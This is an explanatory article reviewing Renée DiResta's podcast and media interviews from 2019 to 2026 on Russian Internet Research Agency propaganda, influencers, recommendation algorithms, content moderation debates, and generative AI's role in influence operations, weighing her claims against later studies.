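# Renée DiResta's podcast and media interviews on propaganda and AI

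## The 2019 interviews with Sam Harris and Joe Rogan on Russian propaganda

Renée DiResta (born 1981) is an American researcher who studies how propaganda spreads online. Propaganda is a deliberate, systematic effort to shape beliefs or behaviour with biased or misleading information. She earned a degree in computer science and political science from Stony Brook University in 2004, and in 2015 co-founded Vaccinate California, which campaigned for vaccination. By 2018 she was director of research at New Knowledge, a company that tracked disinformation, and head of policy at the non-profit Data for Democracy. New Knowledge was soon criticised over an experiment in an Alabama election. She later managed research at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a centre that studied online abuse, until June 2024. Georgetown University announced her appointment as associate research professor that October.

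The 2019 interviews grew out of work for the US Senate. In March 2018 Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent, Alphabet, gave the Senate Intelligence Committee posts by the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that ran fake American pages and accounts. The committee asked New Knowledge to analyse them, and DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues published the results in December 2018 as *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*. On 2 January 2019 DiResta appeared on *The Information War*, episode 145 of Sam Harris' podcast Making Sense. Only about the first half hour is free to hear. The comedian Joe Rogan listened to the episode twice and had her on episode 1263 of The Joe Rogan Experience on 12 March.

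### The California vaccine bill

DiResta begins both interviews with vaccines. In *The Origins of Russian Bots w/Renée DiResta*, the opening of Joe Rogan's episode, she recalls having her first baby in 2013 and wanting a preschool where the other parents vaccinated. That led her to look at anti-vaccine activity in California, and then at the fight over SB 277, a 2015 bill to end the "personal belief exemption" that let parents send unvaccinated children to public school. By her account, polls showed about 85% support for the bill, while social media was about 99% against it.

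She and the data scientist Gilad Lotan analysed the Twitter side of the campaign for Wired. io9's *How Anti-Vaxxers Manipulate Twitter To Spread Their Dangerous Message* outlines their method. They took the hashtags that people in the network used and drew each account as a circle, sized by its number of followers within the network. Leaders wrote tweets every day and told followers to post them, according to the passages of the Wired article at downes.ca, and state senators who had voted for the bill received much of the attention.

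DiResta and Lotan calculated that 0.6% of users produced 25% of the anti-vaccine tweets. On average, these users tweeted about 55 times as much as the others. DiResta calls this kind of imbalance the "asymmetry of passion."

A ratio of 55 does not prove manipulation, since a few committed people could produce it in an afternoon. DiResta told Joe Rogan that some of the activity was "very legitimate" and some was a coordinated attempt to game what the platforms amplified. Independent research supports her on the direction of the gap, but not on its size. David Broniatowski and other researchers, whose study of bots and trolls KQED covered, found roughly equal numbers of pro- and anti-vaccine tweets at a time when polls showed that the vast majority of Americans supported vaccination. That is far from 99 to 1, but they studied vaccine tweets in general, while DiResta was describing the fight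 over one bill, which became law.

### How the Russian pages worked

When Rogan calls the Russian accounts bots, DiResta corrects him and says that many were sock puppets, accounts run by real people pretending to be somebody else. Former employees have described the job as social media grunt work, with a daily quota of posts and a target for engagement. She also cites the US indictments, which describe staff meetings much like those at a technology company and advice to keep white people out of memes meant for Black LGBT readers.

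An operator started by creating a page for one group of Americans and filling it with things that group already liked. LGBT United had a rainbow heart for a logo and a matching Instagram account, and its posts were written as if by a young lesbian with crushes on actresses. A page for Black women would have posts on hair, fashion and raising children. DiResta told Joe Rogan that, apart from the sometimes wonky English, she could hardly tell LGBT United from a real page, and that nothing on it was radical or divisive. The operators kept posting like this for months, often for years.

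Occasionally the pages slipped in a political post, with a message DiResta paraphrases as "as this kind of person we don't believe this". Her examples are posts on an LGBT page implying that everyone in the group dislikes Mike Pence, and posts on a page for Black readers implying that no one in the group would vote for Hillary Clinton. By then followers had long agreed with the page about hair or actresses, so the political view could pass without argument as one more thing the group took for granted.

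Operators also steered followers of one page to related pages. DiResta and colleagues call the result a "media mirage", in which anyone who liked one of the pages for Black readers would see posts from dozens more, mixed in with material from real Black media. The agency used this tactic less broadly than its others. On Facebook, it linked its pages this densely only for Black audiences, and DiResta and colleagues found very few links among the pages for the left or the right. On Instagram, it did more to connect its right-wing accounts, and told their followers to look up its "partners".

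Operators also used this trust to ask followers to hand out fliers, photograph protests and teach self-defence classes. One account offered free counselling to people with sexual addictions. *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* describes this as an opportunity for blackmail.

When a page failed, the agency renamed it. DiResta gave Rogan the example of an Instagram account called Army of Jesus. Among the images filed under that name, she found hundreds of raunchy Kermit the Frog memes, followed by a post in which Homer Simpson announced that he was taking over Kermit's page, and then Simpsons memes. The operator didn't start posting about Jesus until January 2016, 915 posts in. The change worked. One picture of Jesus drew 87,750 likes in March, and the same picture drew 84,469 when the operator reposted it in June.

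DiResta presented this as fact on the show, but in the report she and her co-authors say that Instagram's staff may have attributed the Kermit posts to the wrong account, or that Army of Jesus may only have been sharing another account's jokes. They think it more likely that the account was renamed, because they saw this happen elsewhere. One account posted local news from Jackson, Mississippi, for almost exactly a year, went quiet, returned the day after the 2016 election as a Black gun-rights account, and later adopted the Guy Fawkes mask of the hacker group Anonymous. The agency may have renamed accounts just to keep their followers. DiResta gave Rogan another possible reason, that an account with a two-year history looks less suspicious when it starts posting about politics than one opened yesterday.

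### The size of the operation

DiResta's figures wander a little between the two shows, as figures do when people talk. The counts in the report settle them.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Pages or accounts | 81 | 133 |
| Posts | 61,483 | 116,205 |
| Followers | 3,334,202 | 3,391,116 |
| Engagements | 76,505,149 | 187,264,079 |
| Engagements per post | 1,244 | 1,611 |

An engagement is a like, comment, share or reaction. Instagram offered only likes and comments but still had more engagements per post than Facebook. The machine-made transcript of the Rogan episode gives the number of Facebook pages as 88 instead of 81, a minor error. DiResta also says in the episode that the top ten or so pages had "upwards of 500,000 followers". If she meant each page, the figure can't be right, because ten such pages would have at least five million followers and all 81 together had 3.3 million.

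The results were also more uneven than the averages show. Only 33 of the 81 Facebook pages had more than 1,000 followers, and the top 20 did far better than the rest. One meme from the page South United received 986,203 engagements, more than 1% of the Facebook total. DiResta and colleagues had no data on fake likes and assumed that the Facebook engagement came from real people. They say click farms, businesses that sell likes, may have produced some of the Instagram engagement.

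The agency directed most of its effort at Black Americans. It aimed 30 of the Facebook pages at them (1.19 million followers), compared with 25 at the right (1.45 million) and 7 at the left (0.69 million). On YouTube, 1,063 of its 1,107 videos dealt with Black Lives Matter and police brutality. This effort drew proportionately less engagement, at least on Facebook, where only two of the top ten pages by engagement were for Black audiences.

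Most of the material had nothing to do with the candidates. About 7% of Facebook posts, 18% of Instagram posts and 6% of tweets mentioned Trump or Clinton by name. "The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency" puts election-related posts at 11% of the content and 33% of the engagement across the platforms, but these percentages seem to have been calculated by dividing by the non-election total. The paper counts 686,000 election-related posts and 6.5 million others, with 82 million and 246 million engagements respectively, so the correct shares are about 10% and 25%.

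### Three causes

DiResta (2018) explains why this was possible in *Of Virality and Viruses*, an essay from two months before the Harris interview. She names three causes, which have little to do with Russia, and uses the anti-vaccine movement as her case study.

One is that audiences gathered on a handful of platforms. Anti-vaccine pages existed in the days of Geocities and early blogs, but they were hard to find and didn't spread. Once most people were on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, a propagandist no longer had to reach the whole internet, as she told Rogan, and could concentrate on a few sites.

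Another is precise targeting. The platforms build a profile of each user from what they read and like, and sell access to it. Facebook's advertising tool suggested anti-vaccine keywords as interests, and activists used it to target new parents and pregnant women. The IRA bought ads in the same way. In autumn 2016 it aimed an ad at people in parts of Pennsylvania who had an interest in Donald Trump and the job title "Coal Miner". According to the report, the ad cost 876 roubles (about $13), appeared 1,225 times and got 77 clicks. That 6% click rate is several times the Facebook average of 0.9%, which suggests the ad was well targeted, though 77 clicks is a small total.

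Algorithms were also easy to game, because ranking software put popular posts first regardless of who had made them popular or whether they were true. DiResta sums this up as "if you make it trend, you make it true". Google completed the word "vaccine" with "causes autism", and a Facebook search for the word returned almost only anti-vaccine results.

DiResta also discussed the recommendation engine, the software a platform uses to suggest pages and groups that a user did not ask for. She had set up a test account and joined anti-vaccine groups with it. Facebook then suggested groups on Pizzagate, the false story that leading Democrats ran a child-abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria, though nobody had used the account to search for it. She thinks the software made the suggestion because its data showed that people who join one kind of conspiracy group tend to join another.

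This is one account of what Facebook suggested, and it doesn't show how many people accepted the suggestions. Facebook acknowledged to the Senate that its engine had recommended the Russian pages but wrote that this was "not the primary way" people found them. DiResta and colleagues could not check this because Facebook gave them no record of how followers arrived. The partial data they had was mixed. Back the Badge, a pro-police page, had 110,912 followers but only 73,151 clicks on its ads, so a good part of its audience must have come some other way. Brown Power had 694,633 ad clicks and ended with 204,331 followers. How much of the IRA's audience came from recommendations is still unknown, at least outside Facebook.

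### Behaviour rather than content

If the weakness lies in the platforms, they have to address it, and DiResta proposed to Rogan that they moderate behaviour. In another part of the episode, Joe Rogan's *Silicon Valley Struggled Over What to Do About ISIS Fanboys*, she goes back to 2015, when 30,000 to 40,000 Twitter accounts cheered for the Islamic State. Nearly everyone agreed that beheading videos should come down, but some people feared that removing the fan accounts would stifle free expression and wondered what would come next. US law left the decision to the platforms, since Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives them the right to moderate but doesn't require them to.

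By 2019 the complaint was the opposite, and Rogan cited Twitter users who had lost their accounts for posting "learn to code". DiResta answered that some people had posted the phrase as a taunt while others had added jokes about ovens, and that a ban on the phrase would catch both. She would instead look at whether an account is what it claims to be, whether accounts coordinate, and how a message spreads. She noted that Twitter's Jack Dorsey and Vijaya Gadde had said something similar on Rogan's show.

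The IRA is a good case for her rule. Its operators lied about who they were, but much of what they posted was memes that real Americans had made and went on sharing, so a moderator who looked only at the picture would have had no reason to remove it.

A rule against coordination fits the case she started with less well. The anti-vaccine activists in California were mostly real people, and a leader who writes the day's tweets for followers to send is doing what all kinds of campaigners do. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how much coordination is too much, which brings back much of the argument the rule was meant to avoid. Detection can also go wrong. DiResta and her co-authors noticed that Twitter had listed a couple of real accounts as Russian and missed some Russian ones.

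DiResta had not always kept to the distinction between content and behaviour. In her November 2018 essay, she wanted the platforms to do more "to stop the transmission of false narratives", which is a judgment about content. A month later, in the Senate report, she and her colleagues called it a trap to treat the matter as "a problem of false stories". The two positions are compatible, since a health lie may be harmful whoever posts it, but they call for different rules. On Rogan's show, she argued only for rules about behaviour.

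### Did it work?

DiResta told Joe Rogan "we have no idea" whether Russian propaganda swung the election. The answer in the report is the same, because the platforms had left out the comments and any record of what people did after they saw a post. She did claim that trolls can change the tone of a group they join by stretching what its members will tolerate. That is plausible, but she offered no measurement of it.

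Sceptics were already asking for evidence that the IRA's campaign had worked. *Yes, Russia Abused Facebook. But Did It Work?* (The Moscow Times, 2018) cited a study of 15 commercial ad campaigns that found a statistically significant effect on sales in only eight. Companies often can't show that their ads work even with sales data, so likes and shares won't show that the IRA's posts did.

The most thorough test so far came four years later, in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter names, in three waves between April and October 2016 and again after the election. The researchers collected the 1.2 billion posts made in the eight months before the election by accounts the respondents followed, and picked out those from accounts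 that Twitter had identified as Russian. They then compared each respondent's views and voting intention in April with their later views and vote.

One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median feed contained none. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the posts went mainly to people who already leaned towards Trump.

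The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in issue positions, perceived polarisation or votes. It estimated the effect of the Russian posts on the Trump vote at −0.18 percentage points, a very slight shift towards Clinton, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The interval doesn't exclude an effect as large as Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but the data contain no evidence of one, and Clinton would have needed to win other states as well.

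The findings of Eady and colleagues count heavily against the claim that Russian tweets elected Trump, which DiResta never made. They bear less on the method she described. She and her co-authors thought the Internet Research Agency used Twitter mostly for opportunistic chatter and built trust slowly on Facebook and Instagram. Eady and colleagues studied only Twitter and could not see which posts people read. They stress that they cannot confidently call the relationships causal, because nobody assigned the posts at random.

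Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout*, studied 2016 Facebook ads that told people to boycott the election, promoted third-party candidates or attacked the candidate the viewer might have supported. Volunteers had installed a browser tool that recorded the ads they saw, and the researchers checked state voter records to learn who had voted, according to UW–Madison's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*. The buyers had aimed the ads at non-white voters in minority-majority counties of battleground states. Turnout was about 1.86 percentage points lower among people who saw the ads, and Kim and colleagues put the drop at about 17% in the most precisely targeted groups. They argue that earlier studies found no effect because they averaged over everybody, which hid the effect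 on a few people.

This fits one part of the Senate report fairly well, since DiResta and her co-authors had found that the IRA aimed its stay-at-home messages almost exclusively at Black users of Facebook and Instagram. But the IRA bought only "many" of the ads according to On Wisconsin (2026), and "some" according to WCCN, so the whole effect can't be attributed to Russia. WCCN also converts the 1.86 into about 4.7 million people, which is close to 1.86% of all American adults and would make sense only if nearly all of them had seen the ads. And people whom advertisers target as likely to stay home may have been more likely to do so even without the ads, a problem that voter records do not solve.

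Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem with a randomised experiment on more than 60,000 people, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. Removing political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users before the 2020 election had no measurable effect on their attitudes, knowledge or behaviour. The experiment covered ordinary political advertising in a different year, and its result is the sort of average that Kim and colleagues distrust, but it still makes large effects from a few thousand Russian ads hard to believe. Turnout may still have dropped among small groups of targeted voters, and no study comparable to the Twitter one has tested the Facebook and Instagram pages that DiResta thought mattered most.

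The clearest real-world harm in DiResta's own writing involves vaccines. Anti-vaccine groups worked on the Somali community in Minnesota for years and brought in Andrew Wakefield, the discredited former doctor behind the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism. DiResta reports that immunisation fell from 88% to 42%, and in 2017 measles infected more than 70 children. This effort too was long and aimed at a small audience, but it also included face-to-face meetings, and no one can say how much social media contributed.

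Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, and so to feed their distrust of elections. DiResta anticipated this in 2019. She told Rogan that getting caught did the Russians little harm, because people who know about fake accounts begin to doubt the real ones. Rogan said that since the Harris interview he had been suspicious of the classic-car pages he followed. DiResta said she wanted people to know that such operations exist without becoming paranoid that they are everywhere, and Rogan replied that he was paranoid.

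## The "Invisible Rulers" interviews on influencers, algorithms and crowds

In 2019 DiResta talked mainly about Russians who posed as Americans. By 2024 her subject was Americans who spread propaganda under their own names, often to millions of followers and for money. Her book *Invisible Rulers* came out that June. In *Understanding the People Who Turn Lies Into Reality*, she told Hendrix (2024), the editor of Tech Policy Press, that making propaganda had become "very democratized" and that everybody was now doing it. She had first pitched a book on propaganda theory. Her agent said nobody wanted an academic treatise, and over the next few months DiResta settled on the influencer as the newest element in how public opinion forms.

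The title comes from Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations who helped promote the First World War, and later cigarettes, to Americans. In *Propaganda* (1928) he wrote of "invisible rulers who control the destinies of millions", meaning the publicists behind politicians. The phrase suits influencers less well, since they are visible. It better fits the platforms' ranking software, which DiResta described in a written interview with Molloy, *The machinery of modern propaganda*, as an invisible force that steers people without their noticing.

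DiResta explained the argument to Sam Harris on 2 August 2024 in *Digital Delusions*, episode 378 of Making Sense (Harris, 2024). Other interviews cover parts of it in more detail.

### Propaganda and persuasion

According to Summify's *Digital Delusions*, a machine-made summary of the episode, DiResta told Harris that propaganda serves an agenda its audience can't clearly see, while persuasion respects the audience's autonomy and doesn't rely on fakery or omission.

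In her conversation with Hendrix, she also distinguished propaganda from rumour, which is unverified information that people pass on because it interests them or might help their community. She had come to dislike the word "misinformation" because people applied it during the pandemic to claims that nobody could yet have checked. An institution loses people's trust when it calls such a claim false and then has to take that back.

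Propaganda is hard to separate from persuasion in practice. DiResta briefly defined it for Hendrix as "information with an agenda", which covers nearly every political campaign, including her own. On the Niskanen Center's podcast (Kabaservice, 2024, *The online misinformation epidemic, with Renée DiResta*), she recalled how Vaccinate California discovered that it could target ads without disclosing who was behind them and use automated accounts to push posts into a Twitter hashtag. The group felt it had to use these tactics because its opponents already did. Its claims about vaccines were true, but if readers mistook the automated accounts for people, using them was fakery by the test she gave Harris.

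### The two-step flow

DiResta's clearest account of how people come to believe propaganda is in Conversations with Bill Kristol's *Renée DiResta* (2025). An old theory held that a message worked like an injection, changing people's minds when they heard it on the radio. Researchers in the 1940s found instead that some people followed the news closely and discussed it with friends, who credited these talks with shaping their vote. The news reached most people in two steps. DiResta dates this to 1947, which is slightly off. Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues proposed the two-step flow in 1944, and the study of women she seems to have in mind came out in 1955.

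On social media one person can take both steps. A Twitch streamer talks to tens of thousands of viewers and answers some of their comments from the chat, so viewers get the news from somebody who also feels like a friend. In The UnPopulist's *How the Right Uses Social Media to Create a Powerful Propaganda Machine*, from the same month, she added that followers see such a person as "just like you".

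Unlike the women in the old studies, who knew their friends, a streamer knows almost none of the viewers. It is an open question whether this one-sided friendship changes minds as effectively as a mutual one. DiResta told The UnPopulist that she hadn't studied how many people change their core beliefs after following a podcast, but she had noticed a change in what people were willing to say.

### Influencer, algorithm and crowd

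The core of the model is a loop, which DiResta described best to Kabaservice. An influencer writes a post, often after testing whether the software currently favours pictures or links. The platform shows it to some of the influencer's followers. If they respond, it shows the post to more people, and like-minded accounts pass it on to their own followers. If the post spreads far enough, it reaches the trending topics list, where strangers see it. Posts that attack another group tend to spread further, and when members of that group hit back, the fight draws in more people.

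Influencers also learn what to post from what the algorithm promotes. DiResta told Hendrix about a comedian whose videos Facebook promoted heavily until he moved on to what was really spam. When Facebook changed what it promoted, his engagement fell almost to zero, and he went looking for whatever the algorithm would promote next.

DiResta also insists that the crowd isn't passive. She told Kristol that things spread because "people hit buttons", though people say something "went viral" as if by magic. With Molloy she broke this down into "click, contribute, commit". A user clicks on a post in their feed, then reposts it or adds their own version, which reaches friends who trust them. Having taken a side in public, the user now has a stake in being right. DiResta credits the French writer Jacques Ellul, who argued in the 1960s that propaganda works best when it invites people to take part.

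In 2018 DiResta used "if you make it trend, you make it true" mostly to describe rankings that activists could game. By 2025 she also used it to describe how people take popularity as a sign that a claim is legitimate, and how those who helped make a claim popular have a reason to defend it.

Popularity online is a poor guide to what most people believe, because people with fringe views often post more about them than the majority does about its own, a pattern called the "asymmetry of passion". Most parents vaccinate their children, nothing happens, and they don't post about it. People who think the earth is round don't start Facebook groups about it. In her interview with Kristol, DiResta called the result a "majority illusion". The illusion puzzled California's legislators during the vaccine fight, but they still passed the bill, perhaps because they could compare what they saw online with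 polls and town halls.

### A rumour about a malaria drug

DiResta's best worked example, which she gave to Hendrix, is hydroxychloroquine. Early in the pandemic, she and seven colleagues at Stanford each tracked how people in one country talked about COVID. In Southeast Asia, doctors and others posted on Facebook that the drug might work. People in Africa, where it is a familiar malaria treatment, also speculated about it. At this stage the idea was an ordinary, hopeful rumour.

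In March 2020, Donald Trump's comments about the malaria drug went viral in the United States. Some people believed it was the cure, while others dismissed it because Trump was promoting it, so a person's opinion of the drug showed which side they were on. After research found that it didn't work as hoped, people in Southeast Asia and elsewhere stopped talking about it, but Americans continued.

The influencer and the crowd are easy to identify here, but the algorithm's role is unclear because DiResta doesn't describe what the ranking software did. The rumour also spread on Facebook in Asia, where it died out. If it lasted only where it had become partisan, American politics explains the difference better than the software does. A president can also reach people through television, and so hardly needs a trending list. The story is good evidence for what she says about identity, but weaker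 evidence for her claim that influencer, algorithm and crowd can't exist without one another.

### Audience capture

Followers also pressure influencers. DiResta told The UnPopulist that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, commenters demanded to know why creators weren't talking about Israel, or about Palestine. Creators usually earn most by appealing to a niche, and they compete for it with others who may be willing to go further. Some end up serving "their audience's worst impulses". Her example is an unnamed, reputable reporter who became a "full-blown UFO crank".

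Followers' existing beliefs also determine what an influencer can safely say. DiResta draws on the sociologist Damon Centola, who studied ideas that spread only when people see several others adopt them. In her account, someone has to risk their reputation by being the first to repeat a strange claim. In 2020, right-wing influencers who passed on rumours of election fraud hedged with phrases like "big if true". By 2022 they had started to drop the hedges, because their audience believed the rumours and repeating them carried no reputational risk.

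This is plausible, but DiResta offers it as an observation, without measuring how common capture is. She says she studies the worst cases and that plenty of influencers resist the pressure. To measure it, someone would have to follow a large group of influencers from the start, including those who never changed. Some who seem captured may have held the same views all along and waited until it was safe to say them.

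### Bespoke realities

When this happens in many groups at once, each ends up with its own accepted facts, which DiResta calls bespoke realities. She contrasts influencers, who sell an identity to a niche, with the mass media that Noam Chomsky criticised in the 1980s, which sold one picture of America to the whole country. She told Kristol that she goes back and forth on which is worse.

Her example from early 2025 is the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which Elon Musk was then attacking. An anonymous user would misread a spreadsheet, Musk would repost the claim, and 30 million people would see it. Fact-checks appeared mostly on Bluesky and Threads and in the mainstream press, where few of the people who believed the claim saw them. DiResta thinks a correction would have had to come from Musk, or perhaps from a note attached to the post.

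She puts much of the blame for such groups on software. She told Kristol that QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers, would never have grown so large without recommendation engines, and called this a hill she would die on. Her evidence is what Facebook suggested to her test account and leaked research in which the company's own staff found that recommendations were leading people into radical groups. This is decent evidence that the engine helped QAnon grow, but it doesn't show how large QAnon would have been without it.

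### What she would do about it

DiResta told Hendrix that she looks to a combination of policy, education and design rather than a single fix, and that she expects least from policy. Most propaganda is legal speech that she doesn't want the government to interfere with, and Congress had not passed even the transparency rules she favours.

DiResta prefers changes to platform design because they work fastest. Platforms could use "bridging" algorithms, which promote posts that people from opposing groups both value instead of posts that start fights. The comedian on Facebook is some evidence that creators respond when the ranking changes. In 2016, Facebook also let go of the people who curated its trending topics after conservatives accused them of bias. DiResta then found a witch's blog about Mercury in retrograde in the science section, and Facebook eventually scrapped the feature. Both examples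 show that defaults matter, but neither tests whether bridging would bring people closer to agreeing on the facts. She also likes Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, and wants platforms to pay the people who write them.

She would also give users more control. With "middleware", outside companies would offer feeds and filters that people could add to a platform, such as a feed that puts posts by women first. On federated networks such as Mastodon, each server sets its own rules. But DiResta told Kabaservice that large platforms have tools for finding images of child abuse that a hobbyist running a server lacks, and that they deal faster with people who publish someone's private address.

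User control addresses the complaint that one owner has the power to decide what millions of people see. It doesn't obviously help with bespoke realities and could make them worse, since people may choose more one-sided feeds for themselves. DiResta has already seen something like this on Bluesky, which gives users the most control and has a reputation as "lib Twitter". She complained to The UnPopulist that the two sides no longer argue in the same place.

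DiResta takes her model for education from the 1930s. Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with a radio audience of about 30 million, had turned from supporting Franklin Roosevelt to praising Hitler. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis handed out pamphlets that named the tricks in such speeches, such as the "glittering generality", and marked them with small symbols that DiResta compares to emoji. She would like to see the same today. But by her account, Coughlin's superiors in the Church finally stopped him, after broadcasters had begun to check his scripts, so the episode is little evidence of whether the pamphlets worked.

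Finally, she wants health agencies and other institutions to speak sooner, and to tell people what they know now and that it may change. But speaking sooner won't be enough on its own. She pointed out to Kabaservice that a doctor who answers a rumour may have twelve followers, while an influencer has millions.

### The debate with Jonathan Rauch

Companies still decide what stays up on the big platforms, and some people think they should remove much less. In autumn 2024 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, debated this on a podcast, *Debating social media content moderation*. The journalist Jonathan Rauch had proposed the debate because he disagreed with friends at FIRE. He and DiResta turned out to be mostly on the same side, against the host, Nico Perrino.

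Rauch argued that a social media company is at once a place for people to speak, a business that needs advertisers, a community that people must want to join, and a publisher that selects material to build an audience, so it has to moderate or it will fail. The First Amendment protects a company's right to exclude speech as well as its users' right to speak elsewhere, so Rauch would tolerate even a site for white supremacists, though he'd dislike it. He agreed with FIRE that taking posts down should be a last resort.

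DiResta went further, saying that removal tends to backfire because it creates "forbidden knowledge". Platforms can also reduce a post's reach or attach a label, and she regards labels as a form of counter-speech. For her, whether a platform should intervene depends on the harm a claim could do. She called Facebook's block on the theory that COVID leaked from a laboratory "a very bad call" because she saw no harm that justified it, but rules on vaccine claims seemed reasonable to her.

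Perrino accepted that companies were entitled to moderate content and asked whether they should. He had no objection to removing a post that gives the wrong voting day, but he considered a claim that an election will be stolen, however foolish, to be an opinion. He thought moderation during the pandemic had reduced trust in health authorities. He also thought platforms were inconsistent, since Trump lost his Twitter account while Iran's supreme leader kept his.

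DiResta answered that companies write their own rules, and that researchers who point out a breach are exercising their own free speech. The Election Integrity Partnership, her group's project on the 2020 election, had reported about 4,000 links. The platforms did nothing about 65% of them, removed about 13% and labeled the rest. This shows that the researchers had no power to censor, but it doesn't answer Perrino's question about whether the rules were wise. DiResta said she knew of no study on the loss of trust. Conservatives may have refused the vaccine because they resented moderation, or because the influencers they followed told them to. Rauch said he didn't know what the best policy would have been.

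All three wanted a public record of government requests to platforms. They disagreed about whether the law should require platforms to disclose how they moderate. Perrino saw a compelled speech problem, DiResta thought the public benefit outweighed it, and Rauch noted that companies could relieve the pressure by voluntarily disclosing more.

The two guests' only real disagreement was over the word "misinformation". DiResta called it "a garbage term", though she allowed that it fits the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism, where the facts are settled. Rauch wanted to keep the word because he thought that without it, people would find it harder to insist that some things are false. Their views are close, since DiResta objects to using the word for questions that are still unsettled, and Rauch wants it for claims known to be false.

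### Staying on message

DiResta returned to The UnPopulist in September 2026 for *Liberals Need to Loosen Up to Play the Social Media Game* (Belvedere, 2026). The magazine subtitled it "their need to stay on message makes them less effective communicators". She had made much the same complaint there in 2025, when she said that the right tries ideas out loud and keeps the ones that catch on, while its opponents test each message in advance and worry about which of their supporters it will offend. She compared the opponents' approach to fighting a propaganda war with explainers.

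The 2026 interview is about *How to Engage with New Media* (DiResta, Kleinfeld and Treadwell, 2026), a guide for non-profit organisations. DiResta told Belvedere that most Americans now form their opinions through creators, podcasts, newsletters and group chats, and that they follow people, not institutions. Somebody talking from their kitchen seems real, while credentials and polish can seem distant. The typical institution finishes a huge PDF, turns it into a few screenshots or a short video, and posts them without joining the conversation. She and her co-authors want chief executives and boards to treat talking with the public as part of the work instead of something that happens afterwards.

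In 2024 DiResta mostly faulted health agencies for being slow and absent. She now argues that even a prompt and accurate statement may fail because it comes from an institution rather than a person, a reason the earlier interviews only touched on. She also uses her model, which had described propagandists, to advise their opponents.

There isn't much evidence yet that the advice works. In August 2024 DiResta admired how Kamala Harris' campaign used memes and ridicule, and how online supporters spread an invented story about JD Vance and a couch, which she said nobody believed. Harris lost, though one election doesn't settle whether the tactic works. A made-up story that people spread for fun is also hard to reconcile with DiResta's own distinction between persuasion and propaganda.

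Audience capture is the other difficulty. A scientist who builds a following by posting from the kitchen will get the same demands in the comments as any other creator, and will learn just as quickly which posts do well. Staying on message is dull, but it gives an expert some protection against saying whatever followers want to hear.

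## What she has said in interviews about generative AI

The Russian operation that DiResta described to Joe Rogan in 2019 needed an office full of people to write posts. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, can do much of that work. In 2020 DiResta had research access to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and wrote an essay for The Atlantic with the model as a kind of co-author. She recalls that its title was a prediction that the supply of disinformation would soon be infinite.

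In her interviews since then, she has talked less about the supply of AI propaganda and more about whether it changes anyone's mind and what happens when people get their facts from chatbots.

### From GPT-3 to chatbots

DiResta spoke to Sheffield (2023), in *Theory of Change #074*, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. She said social media had "democratized dissemination" over the previous ten years, and that the new tools "democratize creation". In 2015 activists used automated accounts to push hashtags into Twitter's trends, until Twitter cracked down on them. She expected bots to return, and those that could write like a person would be harder to spot.

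She was hopeful about AI in content moderation because a language model can take account of how a community talks. A filter that matches banned words can't distinguish an insult from a term of endearment between friends.

AI seems to have been a side issue in her interview for Meduza's *How Russian propaganda and ordinary Americans build 'bespoke realities'* (2024). The outlet introduced the episode with a deepfake video in which a supposed former student accused the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz of sexual abuse. The ten chapters it lists cover topics such as fake accounts, paid influencers and the platforms' dealings with government, and none is about AI.

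DiResta's most detailed interview on AI came a year later, with Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025), on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that builds propaganda software, prompted the interview. She then discussed chatbots as a source of facts with Facciani, in *Bespoke Realities, Invisible Rulers, and the Battle for Truth*. That episode is undated, but it mentions her article on Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company launched in October 2025.

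DiResta gives her current position in an article, *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), rather than in an interview. She writes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns influence public opinion remains uncertain. Her first examples are Iranian propagandists who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to churn out articles.

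### Producing the material

The Internet Research Agency's staff sometimes got American slang wrong, especially when they posed as Black Americans, and they copied other people's content to hide this. DiResta told Rozenshtein and colleagues that operators posing as young conservatives took memes from the activist group Turning Point USA and put their own logos on them. But the copying helped researchers find the accounts. A language model avoids both problems because it writes new text every time and a propagandist can train it on the language of the community they want to imitate.

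DiResta and her colleagues set out this risk in January 2023 in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a report by researchers at Stanford, Georgetown and OpenAI. Josh Goldstein, who worked with her at Stanford, led it. The report looked separately at who runs a campaign, how they behave and what they publish. On the first two, OpenAI summarises the report as predicting that lower costs would let in new propagandists and help those who work for hire, and that campaigns would be easier to scale up.

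*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared articles from a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it began using AI. The site began to cover a wider range of topics, according to ScienceBlog's *AI supercharges Russian propaganda machine without losing its punch*, and some articles still contained the operators' instructions to the model, such as a request for "a cynical tone" about the US government. In a survey of 880 American adults, the AI-written articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

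The claim about quality has less support. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy recall that researchers had expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated, but the campaigns they describe used "AI slop", meaning cheap, low-effort material. This would probably not surprise DiResta, who said of GPT-3 in 2020 that the text only had to be good enough.

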